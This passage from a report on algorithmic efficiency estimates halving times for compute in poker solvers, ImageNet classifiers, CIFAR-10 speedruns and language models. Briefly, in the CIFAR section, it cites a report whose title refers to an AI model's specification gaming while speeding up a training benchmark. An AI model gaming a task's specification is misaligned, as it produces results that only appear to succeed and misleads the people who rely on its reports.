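The estimates also differ in which games they cover. Korkmaz points out that the 26-game benchmark was built from games on which its creators' own system or Rainbow did well. Kapturowski and colleagues object that a budget of two hours of play steers researchers away from games that require long exploration, some of which may be impossible to learn in that time. BBF scored lower on the 29 games outside the benchmark than on the 26 in it, but so did DQN, and BBF roughly matched DQN on both sets with 500 times less data. BBF's saving is therefore better evidence of general progress than EfficientZero's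 500-fold saving, which covers only the 26 games.

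## Poker: large savings and no published trend

There seems to be no published halving time for poker. Grace's 2013 survey did not cover the game, and poker papers report how well a program plays and how much compute it took to build, but they do not fit a trend. Any estimate has to start from the core hours in those papers. A core hour is one processor core running for an hour, which is a cruder measure of compute than a count of operations.

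Nearly all the figures concern Texas hold'em, in which players hold two private cards, share up to five public ones and bet in up to four rounds. The rules fix the bet sizes in limit hold'em, while players choose them in no-limit hold'em. Most programs play "heads-up", meaning against one opponent.

### What a poker program computes

A chess program can look for the best move in a position, but in poker the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it, because someone who bets only with strong cards reveals that they have them. A poker program therefore computes a strategy, which is a probability for every action in every situation. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium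 strategy is to play each option with probability one third.

Programs approximate an equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself, at first at random. At each decision it works out how much more each action would have earned than its current strategy did, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. In the next round it chooses each action with probability

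regret of the action / sum of all positive regrets

and ignores actions whose regret is negative. If folding has a regret of −20, calling 10 and raising 30, the program never folds, calls 25% of the time and raises 75%. In two-player games, the average of these strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Developers therefore solve an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* describes one with about 10¹² decision points.

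Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces an opponent who plays perfectly against it.

### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, changed how CFR treats bad actions. CFR+ resets any negative regret to zero after each round:

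new regret = max(old regret + this round's difference, 0)

Suppose folding has a regret total of −20 and starts to gain 5 a round. CFR would need five rounds before trying it again, while CFR+ would need only one because it resets negative totals to zero. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Tammelin reported that CFR+ typically cut computing time by a factor of ten or more.

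Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, ran CFR and CFR+ on the same small games to the same exploitability. In a coin-matching game, CFR took 3,539 rounds and CFR+ took 343, a saving of 10×. In random games with 1,000 options per player, the counts were 510 and 83, a saving of 6×. With a target ten times stricter, the saving was again larger, at more than 30×, because CFR+ needed 331 rounds and CFR had not finished after 10,000.

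This is the closest poker research comes to controlled retraining. If a round of CFR+ takes about as much compute as a round of CFR, a 10× saving over the seven years between them gives a halving time of 25 months. The other two savings give halving times of 32 months and less than 17 months. These figures spread a single jump over seven years and leave out faster versions of CFR that appeared in between.

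CFR+ made it possible to solve heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the computation, and the team first published the result in January 2015. The computation ran on 4,800 cores for 68.5 days, or 900 core-years (7.9 million core hours). This total includes the work of averaging strategies, but the team later discarded the average because the final strategy was better. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, low enough that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect solution.

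The game has 1.4 × 10¹³ distinct decision points, about 360 times as many as the largest game solved by 2012. In 2005 the record was about 4 million, so the largest solved game doubled in size roughly every 5 months. The researchers also used more compute, so this rate does not give a halving time for the compute needed. Calculating one would require core hours for the earlier solutions, or a later solution of the same game that used less compute.

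Algorithms continued to improve after CFR+. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) presents a variant that beats CFR+ in every game tested. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) still describes limit hold'em as the largest imperfect-information game people play that has been solved.

### The cost of no-limit programs

Top no-limit hold'em programs commonly took a million core hours or more to prepare. *Claudico* (NIPS 2015) reports over a million for the program of that name, which played four leading professionals that year. The table lists later programs, with Cepheus for comparison.

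| Program | Year | Game | Core hours of preparation | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 2015 | Two-player limit | 7.9 million | None |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2016 | Two-player no-limit | 2 million | None |
| Libratus | 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 6 million for the initial strategy | 1,400 cores |
| DeepStack | 2017 | Two-player no-limit | Over 1 million | Yes |
| Slumbot | 2018 | Two-player no-limit | 250,000 | None |
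| Modicum | 2018 | Two-player no-limit | 700 | 4 cores |
| Pluribus | 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 | 28 cores |

The core-hour count for Libratus depends on what it includes. Brown and Sandholm's 2017 breakdown gives 25 million core hours: 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the initial strategy, 3 million for search and 3 million for improving the strategy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives around 15 million for developing the strategies, which doesn't match any obvious combination of these parts.

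### From Baby Tartanian8 to Modicum

Baby Tartanian8 and Modicum are the best pair for estimating a halving time, because they played each other. Brown and Sandholm, in *Baby Tartanian8*, report using 3,408 supercomputer cores for about 600 hours, or 2 million core hours. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reports that the program won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, whose results came out on 13 February. It came first by total winnings. The organisers initially placed it third in a second ranking, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest program, but the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2016) reports that they later moved it to first.

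*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, May 2018) presented Modicum. The program used 700 core hours to compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, and worked out the details by searching during play. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb.

2,000,000 / 700 ≈ 2,900, or 11.5 halvings

27 months / 11.5 ≈ 2.4 months

The saving came from a new way to stop a search early. Chess programs usually do this by giving each position a single estimated value. Brown and colleagues show why that fails in poker, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every option has an average value of zero, so a one-move search rates playing rock every time as highly as the equilibrium mix.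 But a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

Modicum's search stops before the end of the hand and lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of it. The opponent has ten choices at the end of the first betting round and four in the second round: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The search has to find a strategy that holds up against all of them. When the search allowed the opponent only one strategy, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8 mbb, and without search it lost by 57 ± 13 mbb.

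DeepStack also stopped its search early, but it used a neural network that had learned equilibrium values for many possible beliefs about the players' cards. Modicum needed only the values of good replies to one fixed strategy. Brown and colleagues estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as computing a best reply, which helps explain why DeepStack used more than a million core hours.

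### Was the strength equal?

The direct match suggests that Modicum and Baby Tartanian8 were about equally strong, with Modicum slightly ahead. But Baby Tartanian8 did better against Slumbot, winning by 36 ± 12 mbb, compared with 11 ± 9 mbb for Modicum.

Match results are also a poor measure of how a program would do against an opponent who studies its weaknesses. Bowling and colleagues tested several versions of the limit program Hyperborean. The 2009 version lost to Cepheus by 19 mbb and the 2008 version by 23, so the newer one looks slightly better, but its exploitability was 441 mbb, compared with 267 for the older one. Brown and colleagues expect Modicum to be far less exploitable than Baby Tartanian8, partly because it calculates a reply to unusual bet sizes rather than rounding them to a familiar size. They avoided such bets in the matches, so Modicum did not benefit from this ability.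 At equal exploitability, the saving might be larger than 2,900×.

On the other hand, Baby Tartanian8 may not have needed all of its 2 million core hours. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports a test of the Libratus blueprint without search. The blueprint had taken three times as much computation as Baby Tartanian8 but lost to it by 8 ± 15 mbb, which is no measurable difference. This evidence is imperfect because Brown and Sandholm had kept the blueprint coarse in the last two betting rounds, where search would replace it. If 500,000 core hours would have been enough for Baby Tartanian8, the halving time is 2.8 months.

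The competition's 200 GB limit also forced Brown and Sandholm to compress a 16 TB strategy, mostly by keeping a single action for each situation. Modicum therefore played against a compressed version of the strategy that the 2 million core hours had produced. It is unclear whether the compression weakened Baby Tartanian8, because removing rarely used actions can help against an opponent that doesn't adapt.

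### Work moved from preparation to play

Baby Tartanian8 looks up its moves in a table, which takes almost no computation. Modicum takes an average of 20 seconds per hand on four cores, or about 0.02 core hours. The total saving therefore depends on how many hands it plays:

| Hands played | Modicum's total core hours | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 2,900× | 2.4 months |
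| 120,000 | 3,400 | 590× | 2.9 months |
| 1 million | 23,000 | 87× | 4.2 months |
| 10 million | 223,000 | 9× | 8.5 months |
| 90 million | 2 million | None | None |

The second row is the length of Libratus's match against four professionals in January 2017. One four-core machine would take 57 years to play ninety million hands, so for any ordinary use Modicum needs much less computation in total. But a website serving many players at once could play that many, and the lookup table might then need less computation.

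Stockfish's developers moved work in the opposite direction, from search to training.

### Were the processors comparable?

Brown and colleagues don't name Modicum's processor, so the core hours can't be converted to operations. The effect on the halving time is probably small. If Modicum's cores were twice as fast as Baby Tartanian8's, the saving in preparation would fall to about 1,400× and the halving time would rise to 2.6 months. Spreading a computation over 142 machines can also waste processor time that a small computation wouldn't, which would have a similar effect.

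The 700 core hours cover only the blueprint. Brown and colleagues put the whole preparation, including the values used in the search, at under 1,000 core hours, which gives a halving time of at most 2.5 months. The totals for Modicum and Libratus both exclude failed experiments, and experiments and evaluation took more than half of all core hours for Libratus. Modicum's developers based its bet sizes mainly on what earlier top programs did, so it benefited from computation that its total leaves out.

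### Other pairs and later solvers

Libratus and Pluribus can't be used to measure a halving time at fixed performance, because Libratus played one opponent at a time and Pluribus played five. Both beat professionals, but that doesn't make their performance equivalent, especially since an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing when there are more than two players. Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours, which cost about $144 according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The Libratus blueprint took 480 times as many core hours, and the university's account of 15 million core hours would make the ratio 1,200. If the two programs were comparable, these ratios would give halving times of 3.4 and 2.9 months over the 30 months to July 2019.

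Slumbot shows how much a pairwise comparison depends on the choice of the older system. It won the 2018 competition after 250,000 core hours of preparation, but lost to Modicum, a program from the same year that took 700 core hours to prepare. Slumbot used about 360 times as many core hours, but there was almost no time between the two programs, so the halving-time formula gives no useful answer.

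Some later work aimed at generality or playing strength rather than lower compute. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) replaced hand-designed abstractions with neural networks and performed competitively with specialised poker methods. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) reports wins over Slumbot and another public program, OpenStack. Calculating a halving time from a win would require knowing how much compute both sides used.

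The speedup from even a single technique varies. Skipping actions with very negative regret made CFR more than ten times faster in small games, and Brown and Sandholm thought the gain grew with the size of the game. In Libratus, a version of the same idea gave a threefold speedup.

The poker results are good evidence that one new method can cut the compute needed to prepare a program by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but they don't provide a rate of progress comparable to those for Atari or ImageNet. The 2.4-month figure comes from a single pair of programs by one research group, which built the older program to win a competition and the newer one to show how little computation was enough.

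## ImageNet: two methods and two answers

Poker's halving time came from one pair of programs by one research group. ImageNet offers a much better record, because many groups have tested image classifiers on it since 2012. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with its best guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses.

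Two studies estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed to train a network to a given accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained old and new networks to the same accuracy and found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to published results and found about 9 months.

### Training networks to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet, from 2012, started the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained a modern copy of it, which reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, and made this the target. They compared it with 15 later networks, most of which they trained from public example code with the suggested settings. For each network, they recorded how many passes through the training images it needed to match AlexNet, and calculated

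training compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes

AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to process an image, or three times as many with the backward pass included. Ninety passes through the training set take 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 3.1 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for a day). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and needs four passes, so training it takes 44 times less compute.

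The table lists each network that set a record, with the dates that OpenAI gives. The last two columns multiply to the total saving.

| Network | Date | Teraflop/s-days | Total saving | From fewer passes | From cheaper passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
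| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44× | 22× | 2× |

GoogLeNet learned in far fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute. ShuffleNet, which its developers designed to be small, saved more by reducing the compute each pass took.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six savings gives a halving time of 15.8 months, which matches the reported 16. The endpoints alone give 15.4 months, because a 44-fold saving over 84 months is 5.46 halvings.

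Hernandez and Brown credit several design changes but ran few experiments to separate their effects. One was batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had reported that it cut the compute needed to reach another network's accuracy by a factor of 14. Choosing a suitable size also helped. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a larger network from 2015, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. The 44× figure excludes the compute for the automated search that EfficientNet's developers used to design their network.

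The study also includes a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 matched it four years later with a reported 10 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown give a halving time of 17 months, but a tenfold reduction over four years implies 14.4 months.

OpenAI's list has further errors for this pair. It dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, although the paper appeared that December. Its compute figures (17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days) imply a 23-fold saving, but the 0.75 probably leaves out the backward pass, since it amounts to fewer operations per image than the smaller EfficientNet-b0 needs with that pass included. Tripling it to include the backward pass reduces the saving to 7.6×. With the corrected date, the halving time is about 14 months, close to the result for AlexNet's accuracy even though the target is harder.

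The compute needed to run the networks fell at a similar rate. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving time of 15 months.

### How much the 44× depends on training choices

AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final level, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30× instead of 44×. The halving time calculated from the endpoints would then be 17 months instead of 15.4.

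The learning rate, which sets the step size at each update, can matter more. The standard recipe cuts it tenfold every 30 passes, and many networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore gave every network except AlexNet a schedule that declines smoothly. This often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If EfficientNet had needed 2 to 4 times as much compute, the halving time would be 19 to 24 months. Because AlexNet kept its original schedule, part of the measured progress may come from a change that would have helped AlexNet too.

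EfficientNet's own figure also depends on small details. Its developers supplied it after shortening the warm-up from five passes to one. The warm-up is the initial phase of training, in which the learning rate rises. The network then matched AlexNet after four passes, before the original warm-up would have ended. With so few passes, even rounding matters, since the saving would be 35× with five passes and 59× with three.

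Other choices probably make progress look slower than it was. Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks for reaching a low accuracy quickly, and they didn't count the gains from lower-precision arithmetic. They also measured progress from AlexNet onward, so the 44× excludes whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods.

### Fitting an equation to published results

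Erdil and Besiroglu used a dataset of 124 vision models, with at most three from any paper, and trained no networks themselves. They estimated each model's training compute from its design, its training images and the number of passes over those images. They excluded re-implementations of earlier networks and any network that came from an automated search, because such networks probably scale differently. This rule excluded EfficientNet, the last record holder in the earlier study.

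Their equation predicts top-1 accuracy from effective compute and effective data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and compute and data are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the equation multiplies the two factors, too little data limits accuracy even when compute is unlimited.

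One year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress therefore equals about 1.5 doublings, so the compute needed halves every 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is an average over 100 refits, each to a random resample of the models. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Its ends are imprecise because, with 100 refits, they depend on a few extreme results, and 2 to 5% of the refits converged on a very different solution.

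The paper also reports that algorithms expand effective compute by about 101% a year. This rate compounds continuously, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year, and the halving time is again about 8 months. If the 101% were ordinary annual growth, the halving time would be 12 months.

To divide the credit for higher accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values. This method switches each factor from its old to its new value, in every possible order, and averages the gain that each switch brings. The shares vary a lot with the pair of models:

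| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Overall, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data, with the balance shifting from algorithms towards compute over the years. As with chess, these shares don't measure how fast algorithms improved or show what would happen if compute stopped growing. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the study, objected that researchers find better algorithms by using compute for experiments, and that a comparison of final training runs leaves this compute out.

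Erdil and Besiroglu also separated algorithms that save compute from algorithms that save data. Compute-saving progress explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-saving progress. The estimate for data is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from a 47% decline in efficiency per year to a 134% gain. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers said that more than half of the models had used the same training set. Most of the others had first trained on a larger and somewhat different collection of images, which is not the same as having more ImageNet data. The finding that algorithms mainly save compute may therefore partly reflect how little the data varied.

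### Why the results are 16 and 9 months

The two studies are statistically consistent, because the second study's interval of 4 to 25 months includes the first's estimate of 16. Together they don't show that progress sped up. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one constant rate to the whole period, and they warn that their data are too poor to show whether the rate changed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a policy paper, nevertheless describes their study as extending the first to 2022 and finding an even faster rate.

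Erdil and Besiroglu explain the gap mainly by arguing that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Hernandez and Brown's own measurements somewhat support this. ResNet-50 is far more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it reached AlexNet's accuracy with only 2.2 times less compute, a smaller reduction than GoogLeNet had achieved a year earlier. VGG-11, which is also more accurate than AlexNet, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Measuring compute to a fixed low target captures little or none of the benefit of reaching accuracies that AlexNet could not.

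Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem, and were surprised that using ResNet-50's accuracy as the target gave nearly the same halving time. This gives the fixed target some support. Two targets are only a weak test, but both results come from counted operations rather than an assumed equation.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated halving times for different targets from their fitted equation, and these don't explain the gap either:

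| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, the equation gives 7.7 months, not 16. Their statement that the choice of target can change the estimate tenfold depends entirely on the last row, which probably reflects the limit that data puts on accuracy. With only ImageNet's training images, the equation limits accuracy to about 86% in 2012 and 88% in 2022, however much compute a model uses. Close to that limit, a small gain in data efficiency can replace a very large amount of compute.

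However, the equation can't fully test the objection, because it assumes that a year of progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. If newer methods help large models more than small ones, an experiment at AlexNet's accuracy would show slow progress, while a fit to models of all sizes would give a faster average rate and apply it to small models too. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this possibility themselves, citing a test by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a small version of a modern design, the Vision Transformer, performed poorly with only as much compute as a 1989 network. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gained in language models to changes whose benefit grows with scale.

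Their second explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained all the networks with modern software, such as faster libraries for graphics processors, which hides part of the progress. This is less convincing, because both studies mostly counted operations, and a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations. Faster software could affect only the models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time.

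Differences in how the networks were trained may matter more. Hernandez and Brown trained most networks with the same optimizer, batch size and number of passes through the data, so they mainly measured improvements in network design. Published results also reflect better training methods, such as new ways of altering the images to add variety.

Leaving out EfficientNet does not explain the gap between the two estimates. Without it, Hernandez and Brown's series ends in June 2018 with a 25-fold saving, and its first and last points imply that the compute needed halved every 15.7 months.

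Finally, the fitted equation may attribute improvements wrongly between compute and date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use more compute, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates progress, while if they use less, it overestimates progress.

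In Whitfill's simulation of language-model data, a true rate of 45% a year produced an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and compute was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on invented assumptions about how much algorithms differ within a year. The objection also applies to vision, but the direction of the error is unclear there, because designers of small networks for phones combined efficient methods with little compute, while large companies may have had both the best methods and the most compute.

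Differences in scale and training recipes seem the most plausible reasons for the gap, apart from chance. Fitting Erdil and Besiroglu's equation to Hernandez and Brown's networks would help separate the effect of the method from that of the data, but nobody seems to have published such a fit. Ho and colleagues later fitted a similar model to text, and their result fell inside the interval for vision.

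### Cost fell much faster than compute

Hernandez and Brown also mention that the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. These figures come from Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a contest that ranked entries by the time and money they needed to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, but its date on the leaderboard is September 2018. The starting entry that Stanford DAWN lists, from October 2017, cost $1,112.64, and the fall from that price is 88-fold.

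The cost of training fell 88-fold in 11 months, halving every 1.7 months. That halving time is nearly ten times shorter than the one for compute. The starting entry trained a ResNet-152, a deeper network than necessary, for ten days on eight older graphics processors. According to Stanford DAWN, the best price was $358 by January 2018 and $49.30 by April. The entry at the end of the period, at $12.60, used a smaller network, ResNet-50, on one of Google's TPUs, so part of the fall came from newer hardware.

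Progress then slowed sharply. Over the next 18 months, the cost fell at a rate that would halve it about every 24 months, reaching the last record of $7.43 in March 2020. Most of the first year's fall probably came from removing waste in the starting entry.

Training time is an even worse measure of compute, because developers can shorten it by adding machines. The team behind the $7.43 entry needed 21 minutes and 38 seconds on one machine. On 16 machines it needed 2 minutes and 38 seconds, an eighth of the time, but total machine time doubled and the cost rose to $14.42. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* attributes a 477-fold speedup to changes in hardware, software frameworks and algorithms together.

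### Timed contests on a single chip

Timing every entry on the same chip removes the effects of price and extra machines. Developers have done this for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories, with 94% accuracy as the target. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reports that the record on an A100 processor fell from about 10.4 seconds in 2019 to 6.3 seconds in 2023, and then to Jordan's own 3.29 seconds in April 2024. The time therefore fell 3.2-fold in roughly five years, halving about every three years.

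The contest had moved much faster at first. In April 2018, the best DAWNBench entry on a single V100, an older chip, took 341 seconds. The 2019 method takes 26 seconds on the same chip, so the time halved at least every six months. As with cost on ImageNet, a contest's early rate reflects how unoptimised the first entries were more than it reflects the long-run pace of research.

Jordan got the largest single gain by setting the first layer's weights from statistics of the images instead of at random, which more than doubled training speed. The final step, compiling the program, cut training time by 14%, from 3.83 to 3.29 seconds, without changing the operations. Jordan also found that most improvements each saved a fixed number of passes, so their effects added rather than multiplied. Multiplying separately measured speedups, as in the calculation for KataGo, can therefore overstate their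 combined effect.

These methods allow a direct check on whether harder targets show faster progress. Jordan's 2024 methods used 0.36 × 10¹⁵ operations to reach 94% and 7.2 × 10¹⁵ to reach 96%. The later versions listed in Jordan's *cifar10-airbench* need 0.29 × 10¹⁵ and 3.1 × 10¹⁵. The saving was 1.2× at the easier target and 2.3× at the harder one, which supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. But Jordan adapted the first 96% method from the 94% one, so the 96% method may simply have had more room for improvement.

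Over a longer period, CIFAR-10 gives only an upper limit on the halving time. The best method of 2011 reached 80.5% accuracy with 26 times as much compute as Jordan's 2024 method used to reach 94%. If the two had reached the same accuracy, the halving time would be about 33 months. The true figure must be shorter, because the newer method is more accurate.

The contest is still running. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a record of 1.98 seconds before its own tests, in which three AI models tried to speed up the training program. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not beat it.

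### No newer estimate for ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet halving time seems to be the most recent. OpenAI planned to keep a public record of efficiency and invited submissions, but in June 2025 its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* still listed only the original entries. Stanford closed DAWNBench to new entries in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* includes ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the reference network, but NVIDIA lists no image classification among the seven tests in version 5.0, from 2025. MLPerf would be a poor source for a halving time anyway, because it mainly compares hardware and software platforms.

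*Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025) combined several recent techniques in an image-generation model with 140 million parameters. Its results were comparable to those of 685-million-parameter models trained for much longer. The comparison includes neither a count of operations nor a date for the older models, so it can't be used to calculate a halving time.

The two older figures therefore remain the best available for image classification, but they cover 2012 to 2019 and 2012 to 2022, not current progress. One of the researchers behind the 9-month estimate calls ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision. The estimate uses it because older models have no results on better benchmarks. Developers can test an idea on ImageNet directly and adapt their methods to it, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to other images. The same researcher advises against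 using point estimates like these to forecast when AI will reach human-level generality.

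## Language models: predicting a fixed text, 2012 to 2023

The estimates for language come from the same two methods as those for ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown compared individual translation systems and found that the compute needed to match an older system halved every 4 or 6 months, depending on which older system they used. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to published results for 231 language models and found a halving time of about 8 months.

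### Two comparisons in translation

The translation results are for English to French on WMT-14, a standard test from 2014. The older systems, Seq2Seq (2014) and GNMT (2016), are recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The newer system, the Transformer (2017), processes all the words together and can use information from any word when processing another.

The Transformer's developers supplied the points in training at which it had matched the older systems. A small version matched Seq2Seq after about 20% of its training, and a large version matched GNMT after about 68%. The savings in training compute are therefore

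Seq2Seq to Transformer: 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

GNMT to Transformer: 1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

A 61-fold saving over three years is 5.9 halvings, or one every 6 months. A 9-fold saving over one year is 3.2 halvings, or one every 4 months. (The appendix by Hernandez and Brown says that the 68% refers to the small version matching Seq2Seq. That must be a copying error, because the calculation uses the compute of GNMT and the large version.)

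Both periods are rounded up. Seq2Seq appeared in September 2014, GNMT in September 2016 and the Transformer in June 2017, so the halving times are closer to 5.6 months from Seq2Seq to the Transformer and just under 3 months from GNMT. The compute figure for Seq2Seq is also uncertain, since it comes from the same rough OpenAI estimates as the AlphaGo Zero figure. If the Seq2Seq figure is off by a factor of 2, the saving is 30× or 120×, and the halving time over three years is 7.3 or 5.2 months.

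Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they measure one unusually large improvement from two starting points. Hernandez and Brown group translation with image recognition rather than with Go and Dota 2, because a large research community produced the gains. But all three translation systems came from Google, and two comparisons that share an endpoint are hardly better evidence of a steady rate than the comparisons for Go.

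### The equation for 231 language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Around 231 models had all the information needed for the analysis: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They used at most three models from each paper to keep a few papers from dominating the fit.

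The perplexities come from three benchmarks. Penn Treebank is mostly newspaper articles, while WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 are made up of Wikipedia articles and share a test text. Researchers have used these texts for many years, so models from 2012 and 2023 have scores on the same scale.

The analysis starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

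L is the model's average prediction error per token (a word or word fragment), measured as the natural logarithm of perplexity. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A sets the size of the error from having too few parameters, and α sets how quickly that error shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the error from having too little text, which shrinks as D grows.

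To include algorithmic progress, the study replaces N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g_N and g_D describe how fast better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. If g_D is 0.69, one token has the same effect as two did a year earlier, because e^0.69 is about 2.

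In the main fit, E is zero, because the data could not determine it well. A and B have separate values for each benchmark, and everything else has a single value. Substituting the effective quantities gives

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The fit estimates a and b, the rates at which the two errors shrink each year in models of constant size and with a constant amount of text. Dividing them by α and β gives g_N and g_D, so the halving times for parameters and text are

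T_N = ln 2 × α/a

T_D = ln 2 × β/b

Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the two halving times combine by the formula given earlier:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The number of parameters needed therefore halves only every 11.8 years (141 months), while the amount of text needed halves every 9.2 months. Together they give

1/T = 1/141 + 1/9.2, so T ≈ 8.7 months

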